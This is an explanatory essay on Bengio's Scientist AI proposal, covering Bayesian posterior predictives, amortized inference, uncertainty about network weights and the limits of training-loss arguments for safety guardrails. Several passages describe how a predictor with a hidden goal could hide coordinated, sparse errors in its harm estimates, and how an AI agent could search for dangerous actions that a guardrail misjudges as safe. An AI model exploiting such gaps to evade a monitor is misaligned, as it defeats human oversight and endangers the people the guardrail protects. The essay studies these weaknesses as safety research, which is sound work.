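# Neural networks that output Bayesian posteriors, and uncertainty about their own weights

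## A network that reports Bayesian probabilities, and the weights behind it

A Bayesian predictor estimates a probability by averaging over many theories of the world, counting each theory as much as the evidence warrants. For most practical questions, computing the exact average takes far too much computation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want to train a neural network to approximate it, and to use the result as a safe source of predictions and a check on other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for such a system, called Scientist AI. Averaging is much of the system's appeal, because a predictor that considers every plausible theory is less likely to be confidently wrong about harm. But the trained network has only one set of weights, the numbers that determine its output,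 and another training run would have produced a different set. How much this matters, and whether averaging over the weights as well would make the predictor safer, are open questions.

### Theories and evidence

A theory, in this literature, is a hypothesis about how the world works that assigns probabilities to observations. Bayesian inference starts from a prior $P(\tau)$, the probability of theory $\tau$ before any data come in. The likelihood $P(D\mid\tau)$ is the probability that the theory gave to the data $D$ that actually arrived. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that all theories together sum to one, gives the posterior:

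$$P(\tau\mid D)=\frac{P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\,P(D\mid\tau')}$$

To predict an outcome $y$ in a situation $x$, one takes the probability of $y$ under each theory and averages, using the posterior as weights. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid D)\,P_\tau(y\mid x)$$

Suppose a town wants to put a new disinfectant in its reservoir over the summer, and the only records of its use come from cold water. Under theory A, the chemical always breaks down harmlessly, and the chance of poisoning anyone is 0.001. Under theory B, it turns toxic in warm water, and the chance is 0.9. Both theories assign the same probabilities to the cold-water records, so the records don't favor either theory. If the priors were equal, each theory has a posterior of 0.5, and the posterior predictive probability of harm is about 0.45. Someone who picks one theory,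 without evidence for the choice, will instead report 0.001 or 0.9. If the town refuses any risk above 1 percent but adopts theory A, it will use the disinfectant, with a 0.9 chance of poisoning someone if B is true.

Suppose the town now runs a trial in a warm tank and finds no harm. That result had a probability of 0.999 under theory A but only 0.1 under theory B, so the posterior probability of B drops from 0.5 to about 0.09. The predicted probability of harm drops to about 0.08, which is still well over the limit.

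The prior can matter just as much. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, which gives simpler theories more weight at the start. If B took ten more bits to write down than A, its prior would be 1,024 times smaller. With the cold-water records alone, the predicted probability of harm would then be about 0.002, and the town would go ahead. Averaging protects against the harm a theory predicts only to the extent that the prior and the data leave that theory some weight.

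More data usually help. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that the posterior converges on the true theory as independent observations accumulate, provided that the prior gave the true theory some weight and that no two theories assign the same probabilities to the observations. The second condition does not always hold. For example, no number of cold-water records can distinguish A from B. Bengio makes the point more generally with causal models, which specify what causes what. Even infinite observational data can fit several of them equally well, because they differ only in what would happen if somebody intervened.

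### Weights, loss and seeds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input into a list of numbers and passes these through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear steps to produce an output, here a probability. Training starts from random weights. A program then repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes a loss that measures how bad the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss.

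The usual loss for a network that outputs probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If an event occurs, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and an output of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so confident errors produce a large loss. Minimizing this loss on observed data amounts to maximum likelihood, which means finding the single setting of the weights that makes the data most probable.

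The seed is the random number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end at different weights, usually with about the same loss. Some of these differences don't affect the outputs, such as when two units in a layer are swapped along with their connections. Others change the network's predictions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that the data typically underspecify a modern network, meaning that they do not strongly favor any one setting of the weights. They also argue that the settings that fit well represent a variety of explanations of the data.

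### Learning the answer to a long sum

The posterior predictive is hard to use because of the sum it contains. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it is raining. Finding how probable rain is if the grass is wet requires a sum over every other way the grass could have become wet, including snow, sleet, a sprinkler, and all their combinations. Thirty unstated yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations.

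Amortized inference trains a network instead of computing the sum. A simulator generates many mornings, first drawing the weather and then whether the grass is wet. The network takes the state of the grass as input and outputs a probability of rain, which the logarithmic loss scores against whether it rained in the simulation. If it rained on 70 percent of the simulated mornings with wet grass, the answer with the lowest average loss is 0.7, which is the correct conditional probability. After this one-time training, the network answers each query in a single quick pass. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the older alternative, runs a new random walk through the possible explanations for each question. This can be very slow, and the walk tends to get stuck in one cluster of good explanations and miss the others.

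The posterior over theories needs a different method, since no simulator draws theories from it directly. For any proposed theory, one can in principle compute the prior times the likelihood, which is proportional to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues point to generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to generate objects with frequencies proportional to a given score, such as this product. Their training loss reaches zero only when the frequencies are exactly right. A computer generates the training examples, so their supply depends on computing power and not on how much anyone has observed about the world.

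The approach works in small settings. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents by Bayesian rules, cites transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) that match the exact posterior with high precision after training on data from a hidden Markov model, a simple process with an unobserved state. It also cites a network that comes close to the best Monte Carlo methods on two standard families of statistical models. However, it cites tests in which ordinary language models broke rules that any Bayesian predictor of that kind of data must obey, so scale alone does not produce Bayesian behavior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried theory-generating GFlowNets only on short theories in narrow domains.

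### The Scientist AI proposal

In his May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, Bengio sketched two networks, one that samples theories according to their posterior probability and another that learns from the first to answer questions. The 2025 plan keeps this division. A world model generates theories as networks of cause-and-effect statements, and an inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability. The system is meant to have no goals and no memory between queries, and it can affect the world only through the probabilities it outputs. Its designers hope to use it in scientific research and as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

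Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build this kind of AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it had $40 million from philanthropic backers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. Its central network, the Predictor, receives a statement in ordinary language, with or without context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. A language model computes the probability of which words come next, which can differ from the probability that a statement is true because people often write false things. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training text so that most of it records who claimed what, leaving the Predictor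 to estimate whether each claim is true. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might bear on a query, and the Predictor can average its answer over them. This average approximates the full sum over theories with few enough terms to compute.

The guardrail uses the same mechanism. In a hypothetical example from LawZero, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would. Before releasing that number, the system estimates the chance that doing so would lead to harm and compares it with the risk of giving no answer. Here the estimated chance of harm is 30 percent, so the system withholds the number.

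Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe work on this plan as still under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The 2026 paper lists the requirements for rewriting the text but does not give a finished algorithm.

Bengio and colleagues argue for a posterior, even though it takes much more computation than a single well-fitting theory, because ordinary training gives a learner no reason to keep more than one theory. If two explanations fit the data equally well, the learner scores the same whether it spreads its belief over both or commits to one, so it may end up "accidentally putting all our eggs in a single basket". The reservoir example shows the harm this can do. Bengio and colleagues extend the argument to instructions. A safety rule written in plain language has several reasonable readings, and a system that considers all of them can refuse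 an action that is dangerous under only some.

Bengio worries more about an approximate posterior that misses a good theory than about one that includes a wrong theory, which mostly makes the network too cautious. A network that gives a good theory almost no probability will almost never generate it, so the mistake may go undetected unless the theory comes from another source, such as deliberate exploration or a library of theories that humans have already proposed.

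### One network, many theories

Bayesian deep learning, a field older than Scientist AI, applies the same rule to the weights of a network. Let $w$ be a setting of the weights. The posterior over theories and the weight posterior then look like this, side by side:

$$P(\tau\mid D)\propto P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)\qquad\qquad p(w\mid D)\propto p(w)\,p(D\mid w)$$

Predictions follow from the weight posterior just as they do from the posterior over theories, with an integral in place of the sum because weights vary continuously:

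$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

This is marginalizing over weights, which people often approximate with an ensemble of a handful of networks trained from different seeds. Wilson and Izmailov describe ordinary training, which skips the integral, as a crude approximation that puts the entire weight posterior on the one setting that training found. They want to use all settings in proportion to their posterior probability "rather than bet everything on one hypothesis".

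The argument for Scientist AI is nearly the same, but Scientist AI does not marginalize over weights. Bengio and colleagues note that most earlier work combining Bayesian methods with deep learning tried to represent a posterior over weights. They propose instead a single neural network, "not a distribution over neural networks", that generates a distribution over theories. This makes sense because Scientist AI writes its theories out explicitly, so one network can generate as many as the posterior requires. In an ordinary network, only the weights can represent a theory of the data, so uncertainty about theories has to be expressed as uncertainty about weights.

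Still, the single network is a point estimate over weights, so the case against betting on one theory seems to apply to it. When explaining what is wrong with ordinary training, Bengio gives a neural network and its weights as an example of one explanatory hypothesis among many that would fit equally well. A possible reply is that the proposal's training loss has a unique optimum, at which every network would give the same answers. But the authors expect real networks to fall short of that optimum, and they call the remaining doubt about the right probability "computational uncertainty". It is also not clear what the right-hand formula should mean for a network meant to compute a number that the left-hand formula already fixes.

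In the reservoir example, the correct posterior predictive for the question about warm water is 0.45. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds could produce one network that outputs 0.44 and another that outputs 0.002. The second answer adds about 2.1 to the loss on that question. If questions like it make up one in a million of the training examples, the average loss rises by about two millionths, which nobody comparing the two networks' scores would notice. A town using the second network would get almost the same probability as if it had bet on theory A, even though the designers chose this system to avoid such bets.

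## What uncertainty about weights means when the output is already a probability

The two reservoir networks output 0.44 and 0.002 for the same question. Giving each network equal weight produces an average of 0.221. The correct answer, 0.45, is already an average that accounts for doubt about whether the chemical turns toxic in warm water, so before averaging again, one has to know what the second average is over. A distribution over weights can mean at least three things, and different things would reduce the uncertainty in each case.

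### Hypotheses, approximations and training runs

In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, the weight settings are rival hypotheses about the world. Suppose a network learns directly from the cold-water records, and one setting of its weights reproduces theory A's 0.001 chance of harm and another theory B's 0.9. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) gives the usual measure of this kind of doubt, which subtracts the average uncertainty within each setting from the uncertainty of the averaged prediction:

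$$I(y;w\mid x,D)=H\big[\,\mathbb{E}_w\,p(y\mid x,w)\,\big]-\mathbb{E}_w\,H\big[\,p(y\mid x,w)\,\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the weight posterior. With equal belief in the two settings, the total is about 0.99 bits, and disagreement between the settings accounts for about 0.75 of that. More observations, such as the warm-tank trial, reduce the disagreement part.

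For a network that learns to report the target posterior, different weight settings are instead different approximations to a single number. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that the prior, the dataset and the query determine this number uniquely, provided that the prior gave the data and the query's context nonzero probability. The formula above still gives a positive value for outputs of 0.44 and 0.002, but a warm-tank trial would not show which network was closer to the target. It would move the target from 0.45 to about 0.08, and both networks would then need more training. Summing over the theories would show which network was closer, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer the name "computational uncertainty". They add that it resembles the ordinary kind in one respect, since training on more synthetic examples reduces it.

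A distribution over weights can also describe the results that a training procedure tends to produce, much as a defect rate describes a factory. The 2026 paper defines the training process this way, as a distribution over training runs. If 5 of 100 seeds produce a network that outputs less than 0.01 on the warm-water question, the next seed has roughly a 5 percent chance of doing the same, whatever the right answer is. If the network is too small to capture theory B, all 100 seeds might produce networks that output 0.002, with no spread and an error of 0.448.

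An ensemble is a sample of the networks that the training procedure produces. Treating the spread of their outputs as uncertainty about the right answer requires an extra assumption, for instance that the errors of different runs are mostly independent and centered on zero.

### Probabilities for a number nobody has computed

Work on logical uncertainty deals with the general problem of assigning probabilities to statements whose truth is already settled. Before computing the trillionth digit of pi, a sensible person would give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. Yet the rules of probability require a probability of 1 for whatever follows logically from one's assumptions and 0 for whatever contradicts them, so they don't allow 10 percent. The same problem arises for the statement "the target posterior is below 0.5", which is mathematically true or false given the prior and the data. Applying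 Bayes' rule to the same theories again therefore cannot express computational uncertainty. That requires a separate prior over the possible results of the computation.

Probabilistic numerics supplies such priors for ordinary calculations. *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) uses the example of the area under the curve $\exp(-\sin^2(3x)-x^2)$ between −3 and 3. A computer can evaluate the curve at any point in nanoseconds, but the area has no simple formula. The trapezoid rule estimates it by joining a few points on the curve with straight lines and taking the area beneath them. Hennig and colleagues show that this estimate is the mean of a Bayesian posterior, for a prior under which the curve is continuous but rough. The Bayesian version gives the same estimate with error bars.

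The quality of the error bars depends on the prior. This curve is much smoother than curves typical of the rough prior, so the true error shrinks faster than the error bars do. A prior for smooth curves gives better error bars here, but on a rough curve its error bars are far too narrow, while those of the rough prior are accurate. Many priors can give the same estimate with different uncertainties, so someone has to choose between them, a task that Hennig and colleagues call uncertainty calibration. The choice of a prior over a network's weights would need the same kind of justification.

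In one setting the theory is nearly complete. A Gaussian process is a standard method for fitting an unknown function, with an estimate and a variance at every point, but the exact calculation becomes too expensive on large datasets. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, treat the solution of the expensive equations as unknown, and each affordable step of arithmetic as an observation of it. The variance after $i$ steps then has two parts:

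$$\text{combined}_i=\underbrace{\text{mathematical}}_{\text{too few data}}+\underbrace{\text{computational}_i}_{\text{too few steps}}$$

The sum takes little computation, although computing either part alone would take too much. The computational part falls to zero after as many steps as there are data points. Wenger and colleagues also prove that the combined variance is a tight worst-case bound on the squared error of the estimate, relative to how complicated the true function is.

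A guardrail would benefit greatly from a bound like that, but the proof requires the exact answer to be the solution of a set of linear equations, which is not true of a trained network. A trained network also lacks a safe default far from the data. In a Gaussian process, computational uncertainty is low there because the method starts from the prior and the exact posterior hardly differs from it. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, warn that amortized inference becomes less accurate when the process behind new data departs from the one used in training. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

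### What the ordinary weight posterior leaves out

*Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) deals with scientific simulators that turn physical parameters into synthetic observations. A network learns the reverse, a posterior over the parameters given an observation. When each simulation takes a lot of computation, there may be only a handful to learn from, and many weight settings then fit them equally well but give different posteriors over the parameters. Delaunoy and colleagues call this computational uncertainty and account for it by averaging the network's output over the weight posterior.

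The usual prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution. With this prior, the averaged answer is generally miscalibrated even before training, so regions that should contain the true parameter 90 percent of the time contain it too often or too rarely. Delaunoy and colleagues therefore define their prior over the network's outputs, centering it on the simulator's own prior, which is the answer the network would give if it ignored the observation. They then look for a distribution over weights that matches this prior over outputs. With it, they report well-calibrated posteriors from as few as about ten simulations.

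A Scientist AI could generate far more than ten examples, and this changes what the weight posterior represents. The data in the formula are now the $N$ examples that a computer made for training, not the town's records. Call them $S$, and let $L(w)$ be the average logarithmic loss on them. For two weight settings,

$$\ln\frac{p(w_1\mid S)}{p(w_2\mid S)}=\ln\frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)}+N\,\big[L(w_2)-L(w_1)\big]$$

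The prior term stays the same size while the loss term grows with $N$. Let $w_1$ be the network that outputs 0.44 and $w_2$ the one that outputs 0.002, and suppose the average loss of $w_1$ is lower by about two millionths. If the priors are equal, a million examples typically favor $w_1$ by about 8 to 1, and ten million by more than a billion to 1. A difference too small to notice in the scores is therefore enough to decide the weight posterior. With unlimited examples, the posterior concentrates on the weight settings with the lowest loss, which all give the same answers on every query that training covers.

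This helps if the best setting is accurate and training finds it. But suppose the network is too small to get the warm-water question right without doing worse elsewhere, and its best setting outputs 0.2. The weight posterior then concentrates on that setting, so the output has no spread but is off by 0.25. Bengio and colleagues count network size among the computing resources that limit accuracy, and a larger network might remove the error, but the weight posterior covers only settings of the small network.

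Poor optimization causes a different mismatch. Suppose training stops at $w_2$, the network that outputs 0.002. The town then runs $w_2$, even though the exact weight posterior gives it odds of less than one in a billion. Only a search that found $w_1$ would reveal the problem, and anyone who had found $w_1$ would use it instead. Practical approximations to the weight posterior mostly start from weights that training has found, so they can miss $w_1$ too.

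The argument is weaker for rare questions. If one training example in a million is about warm reservoirs, ten million examples include only about ten of them. Those ten are enough to rule out 0.002, but they would favor 0.44 over 0.30 by only about 1.6 to 1, so some real uncertainty about the weights remains, of the kind that Delaunoy and colleagues measure. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) reports that its method gave consistently cautious posteriors with very few simulations, but that the method does not strictly guarantee this and may need orders of magnitude more simulations to predict as well as an ordinary network.

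### When the loss is not a likelihood

The formula also assumed that the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, which is not true of many training objectives. The loss of a GFlowNet, for example, measures a mismatch between two quantities that should be equal, so it does not provide the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs.

The usual substitute is a Gibbs posterior, which gives each weight setting less probability the higher its loss:

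$$p_\lambda(w)\propto p(w)\,e^{-\lambda L(w)}$$

If $L$ is the average logarithmic loss on $N$ independent examples, setting $\lambda=N$ gives the ordinary weight posterior. For other losses, the data don't determine $\lambda$, so a person has to pick it.

The choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether a guardrail blocks an action. Suppose two networks have equal priors and losses of 0.010 and 0.012. The network with the lower loss estimates a 1 percent chance of harm, and the other estimates 10 percent. With $\lambda=100$, the Gibbs posterior weights them almost equally, and the average is about 5.1 percent. The average falls to about 2.1 percent with $\lambda=1{,}000$ and 1 percent with $\lambda=10{,}000$. A guardrail with a 5 percent limit would therefore block the action at $\lambda=100$ and allow it at the two higher values. One could tune $\lambda$ on small problems with known answers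 until the estimated uncertainty matches the actual errors, but we don't know whether the same value would suit problems too large to solve exactly.

### When the average is enough for a decision

Suppose three networks estimate the chance of harm at 1, 1 and 10 percent, and the target posterior is equally likely to be any of the three. The average is 4 percent, just under a 5 percent limit. Is it safe to ignore the disagreement?

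For a single decision with fixed losses, the average of the candidate networks' probabilities is enough. Suppose harm would mean a loss of 100 units and blocking the action a loss of 5, which is where a 5 percent limit would come from. The expected loss from going ahead is 100 times the probability of harm. Averaged over the three candidates, that is 4, the same as if all three had output 4 percent, and less than the loss from blocking. The spread makes no difference because the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

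Uncertainty about the weights does matter if one can do more computation before deciding. Suppose an exact calculation would reveal the target. Two times in three the answer would be 1 percent, and going ahead would have an expected loss of 1. Otherwise it would be 10 percent, and blocking would have a loss of 5. The expected loss with the calculation is about 2.3 instead of 4, so the calculation is worth up to 1.7 units. If all three networks had agreed on 4 percent, and were right, it would be worth nothing. Numerical methods already use uncertainty to decide when to compute more. *A Bulirsch-Stoer algorithm using Gaussian processes* (2019) stops refining a result once its uncertainty falls below a user-set tolerance, and *Robust and integrative Bayesian neural networks for likelihood-free parameter inference* (2021) uses weight uncertainty to help decide which simulations to run next.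 Measuring the uncertainty also takes computation, as *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024) points out, and this reduces the savings.

The spread also matters if the rule is about the target posterior itself. A regulator might require 95 percent confidence that the target posterior is below 5 percent. Here the confidence is only two in three, so the action fails, although the average passes. The 2025 plan proposes a rule of this sort, with confidence intervals around the network's estimates and a stricter threshold when they are wide. A more extreme version uses the highest estimate. Bengio and colleagues suggest the intervals for cases where the network has roughly found a theory but has some details wrong. An interval based on what the network has learned may be too narrow to cover a theory that it missed completely.

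Repeated decisions are different again, because the same error affects every decision. Suppose the guardrail approves 20 similar actions, each independently harmful with the same unknown probability. The expected number of harmful actions is 0.8 whether that probability is known to be 4 percent or has a two-thirds chance of being 1 percent and a one-third chance of being 10 percent. But the chance of three or more harmful actions is about 4 percent in the first case and about 11 percent in the second. If a third harmful action would bankrupt the town, the expected number is not enough to decide whether to approve them.

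### Asking the predictor about its own target

LawZero's researchers have proposed a way to estimate this second level of uncertainty with a single network. The statement "the target posterior for harm is below 5 percent" is true or false given the prior and the data, so one can ask the Predictor for its probability, as with any other statement. Bengio and colleagues point out that this works even if the original question is about something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions, because the prior and the data determine the target posterior even if the original question may never be settled.

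An ordinary output of 0.45 for harm might mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the network has weighed it poorly. These interval queries separate the two possibilities. The correct answer to an interval query is always 0 or 1, so an output of 0.67 can only reflect limited computation. In the example with three candidates, 0.67 would be a reasonable answer to whether the target is below 5 percent.

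The 2026 paper also describes a simpler check. If the Predictor's error is at most $\delta$, the guardrail can require the estimated risk to be at least $\delta$ below the limit. With a limit of 5 percent and an error of at most 2 percentage points, it would allow only actions with an estimated risk below 3 percent. Finding $\delta$ is hard. Bengio and colleagues assume that the error shrinks with computation for nearly all queries that come up in use, but they give no rate, and they list an explicit error estimator as future work. "Nearly all" may also be too weak for a guardrail. An AI agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow is likely to find exceptions, since these include dangerous actions whose estimated risk is too low.

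Interval queries don't remove the need for $\delta$, because they lead to a regress. If the Predictor gives 0.98 to the statement that the risk is below 5 percent, we still need to know how far to trust the 0.98. A further query of the same kind doesn't help, because the target for the interval query is 0 or 1, and asking whether that target is above one half just repeats the query. The same weights also produce every answer, so the answers can agree with each other and all be wrong. For example, a network that outputs 0.002 for the reservoir because it has missed theory B will probably also give a probability near 1 to the statement that the target is below 1 percent.

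Stopping the regress requires evidence from another source. The Explainer could propose the warm-water theory, and the Predictor's answer might then rise from 0.002 to about 0.45, exposing the error. But the Explainer learns alongside the Predictor and may have missed the same theory. Researchers could also test interval queries on problems small enough for an exact sum, and count how often statements given a probability of 0.98 are true. If 98 percent of them are, the outputs are calibrated for problems of that size, but people need a Scientist AI for questions where nobody can compute the sum.

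## Where the uniqueness of the right answer stops

When nobody can compute the exact sum, the Scientist AI proposal relies partly on the argument that the training objective has a single best solution, which would prevent a hidden goal from influencing the answers.

### The argument from a single minimum

Let $Q$ be a predictor, meaning a function that gives a probability $Q(y\mid x)$ for every query, and let $P_n$ be the target posterior after $n$ observations. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require a training objective $J$ that satisfies

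$$J(P_n)=0,\qquad J(Q)>0\ \text{ for every } Q\neq P_n$$

A predictor that differs from the target on even one query therefore has a loss above zero. The next premise is that more computation brings the loss closer to zero and the answers closer to the target. The last premise is that a hidden goal requires that there be alternatives to choose between.

Suppose a regulator asks an AI system how likely a bank is to fail this year. If the system releases 0.9, depositors panic and the bank fails with probability 0.9. If it releases 0.05, they stay calm and the probability is 0.05. Each number is correct once released, so a network free to output either could make failure likely or unlikely without losing accuracy. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that such "degrees of freedom" could let a hidden goal influence the world. Their 2026 design makes the released number part of the query. "How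 likely is failure if the system releases 0.9?" has one right answer, and so does the same question about 0.05. Ordinary program code outside the network, rather than the network's weights, then determines which number to release, by rules that people can inspect.

To conclude that an accurate system is safe, one must also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment. This assumption could fail because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much. Bengio and colleagues conclude that, if the assumption holds, the real system becomes as safe as that guardrail in the limit of unlimited computation. For training that stops earlier, they make a different argument, about how rarely training would produce a dangerous predictor.

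### Different weights, same answers

The requirement on $J$ concerns functions and does not mention weights. Take a tiny network with two hidden units, which computes a score from an input $x$ and converts the score to a probability:

$$z=3\max(0,\,2x)-4\max(0,\,x-1)$$

Swapping the two units along with their connections only changes the order of the terms, so $z$ stays the same for every $x$. Doubling the weight into the first unit and halving the weight out of it also leaves $z$ unchanged, since $1.5\max(0,4x)$ equals $3\max(0,2x)$. A layer of 1,000 units has about $4\times10^{2567}$ possible orderings.

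An objective with a single best function can therefore have an enormous number of best weight settings. This is harmless, because Scientist AI affects the world only through its outputs, and these settings all give the same outputs, as would averaging over them. Having many weight settings with equal or nearly equal loss becomes a problem when they give different answers.

### Queries that training never visits

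The 2026 paper takes the objective to be an average over queries drawn from some training distribution $\pi$:

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[J_{x,y}(Q)\big]$$

If $\pi$ gives a query no weight, the network can answer it in any way without changing $J$. The minimum is unique only if every query has some chance of coming up in training.

In theory, training can cover every possible query, but a real training run is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 pieces. Most are gibberish, but even a run of $10^{15}$ queries would miss nearly all the meaningful ones. The network's answers to the queries it missed depend on how it generalizes, which can vary with its architecture and random seed.

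Bengio and colleagues reply that statements constrain each other. A network that has learned how a chemical behaves at 20 degrees can't give an arbitrary answer about 21 degrees without contradicting itself somewhere. The same applies to paraphrases, translations and logical consequences. They also require that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past. However, they present the extension to new queries as an assumption to test. Consistency alone can't establish it, because a network that has missed a theory can give wrong answers that agree with each other.

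### Conditions that cannot be true

A conditional probability is a ratio, $P(y\mid x)=P(x,y)/P(x)$. If the condition is that the reservoir was both frozen solid and at 25°C at noon, it has probability zero, so the ratio for the probability of poisoning is zero divided by zero. A training loss that penalizes differences between $Q(y\mid x)\,P(x)$ and $P(x,y)$ is then satisfied by every possible output $Q(y\mid x)$, because both quantities are zero.

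Bengio and colleagues identified this gap in 2025 and compared it to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They propose asking only consistent questions, but a question's condition has to be consistent with the training data as well as with itself, and one of their own safety measures could fail this requirement. To stop forecasts from influencing events, they suggest asking what would happen if the AI's output had no effect on the world, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. If the data rule out that scenario, any answer is valid. They therefore propose that a second copy of the system judge whether releasing the answer would cause harm. That question is about the real world, so it avoids the contradiction, but the second copy has to answer it accurately.

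Some contradictions are also hard to spot. A condition might include a claim about the output of a program that takes years to run. If the claim is false, the condition is impossible, and there may be no quicker way to find out than running the program.

A condition with a very small but nonzero probability has a single right answer, but training may barely enforce it. If a simulator supplies the examples and the condition holds in one simulated world in a trillion, the network will rarely or never be trained on it.

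### How a small loss can hide a large error

Even on queries that training covers, the loss never quite reaches zero. Suppose the target posterior for harm is 0.9 and the network outputs 0.01. The expected extra loss on that query is the divergence between the two probabilities:

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99}\approx 3.8\ \text{nats}$$

An extra loss of 3.8 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms) is severe, but if the query makes up one in a million of the training examples, it adds only 0.0000038 nats to the average loss. A network that was perfect except for this error would have about the same loss as one that output 0.5014 on every query where the target was 0.5. The first network would approve an action that is 90 percent likely to cause harm, whereas the second network's errors are harmless. A random test of 100,000 queries would have only about a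 10 percent chance of including the query that the first network gets wrong.

The loss also stops determining a single function when it is slightly above its minimum. Suppose there are a million equally common queries, each with a target of 0.9, and a network's loss is 0.00038 above the minimum. That excess could come from 100 equally large errors. There are about $10^{442}$ ways to choose which 100 queries the network gets wrong, all with the same loss, though a real network could not produce every one of these patterns.

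Most of the patterns of error are scattered mistakes that serve no purpose. To serve a hidden goal, the errors would have to fit together, for example by underestimating the harm of every step in one dangerous plan. The training loss neither favors such a pattern nor penalizes it more than the others. Bengio and colleagues argue that these patterns are extremely rare among predictors with similar losses, but acknowledge that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

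Bengio and colleagues' accuracy result allows the same errors. They assume that the error shrinks on nearly all queries that come up in use, and prove that confident errors then become rare. At a tolerance of 5 percent, for instance, an output below 0.025 is a confident error if the target is above 0.05, as when the output is 0.01 and the target is 0.9. But after any finite amount of training, some of these errors may remain on unlikely queries. They compare these errors to the failure of a well-established scientific theory when an experiment reaches conditions nobody had tested.

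Such queries stop being unlikely once another AI searches for actions that the guardrail will approve. The 2026 paper does not cover adversarial queries.

### Training on questions about harm

The obvious response is to train more on the questions that matter most. Bengio and colleagues require this and call the requirement safety-query coverage. The designers specify a harmful event, such as a mass poisoning. The safety queries are the guardrail's questions about harm, including every query whose released answer could change the probability of that event. Together, these queries must receive at least a share $\tau$ of the training weight.

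If the network makes our 3.8-nat error on a fraction $f$ of the safety queries, by weight, the average loss rises by at least

$$3.8\times\tau\times f$$

If safety queries make up only one in a million training examples, a network could get every one of them wrong and add just 0.0000038 to its loss. If they make up a tenth of training examples, getting half of them wrong adds 0.19, which is easy to notice. Including many safety queries in training therefore makes it very hard for a network to underestimate harm on safety queries in general and still score well.

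The requirement does much less about sparse errors, because it sets a minimum weight for the whole set of safety queries, not for each query. With $\tau$ still at 0.1, errors on one safety query in 100,000 again add only 0.0000038.

A harmful plan can be that sparse. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users would need about 10,000 wrong safety judgments. If training spread its safety weight evenly over a billion queries, those judgments would carry one part in 100,000 of that weight. Raising $\tau$ can't fix this, because even training on only safety queries would make the extra loss just ten times larger.

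A better approach would be to find the errors and train on them directly. Bengio and colleagues note that GFlowNets, the method proposed for sampling theories, can concentrate training on places where the current approximation is poor. But something has to find those places, and a network that is confidently wrong gives little sign of it. It is also hard to decide which queries belong in the safety set. A question about the boiling point of a solvent looks like ordinary chemistry, yet the answer might help someone make a poison. Deciding whether to include it requires predicting the consequences of answering, which is the task the guardrail is being trained to do.

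### Equal scores, different behavior

Researchers had already documented this problem in ordinary machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data. They show that these predictors can behave very differently when the inputs change.

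The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simulated epidemic, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. It is 0.2 per day if $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$, and also if $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5 percent. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value of $D$, and equally good fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

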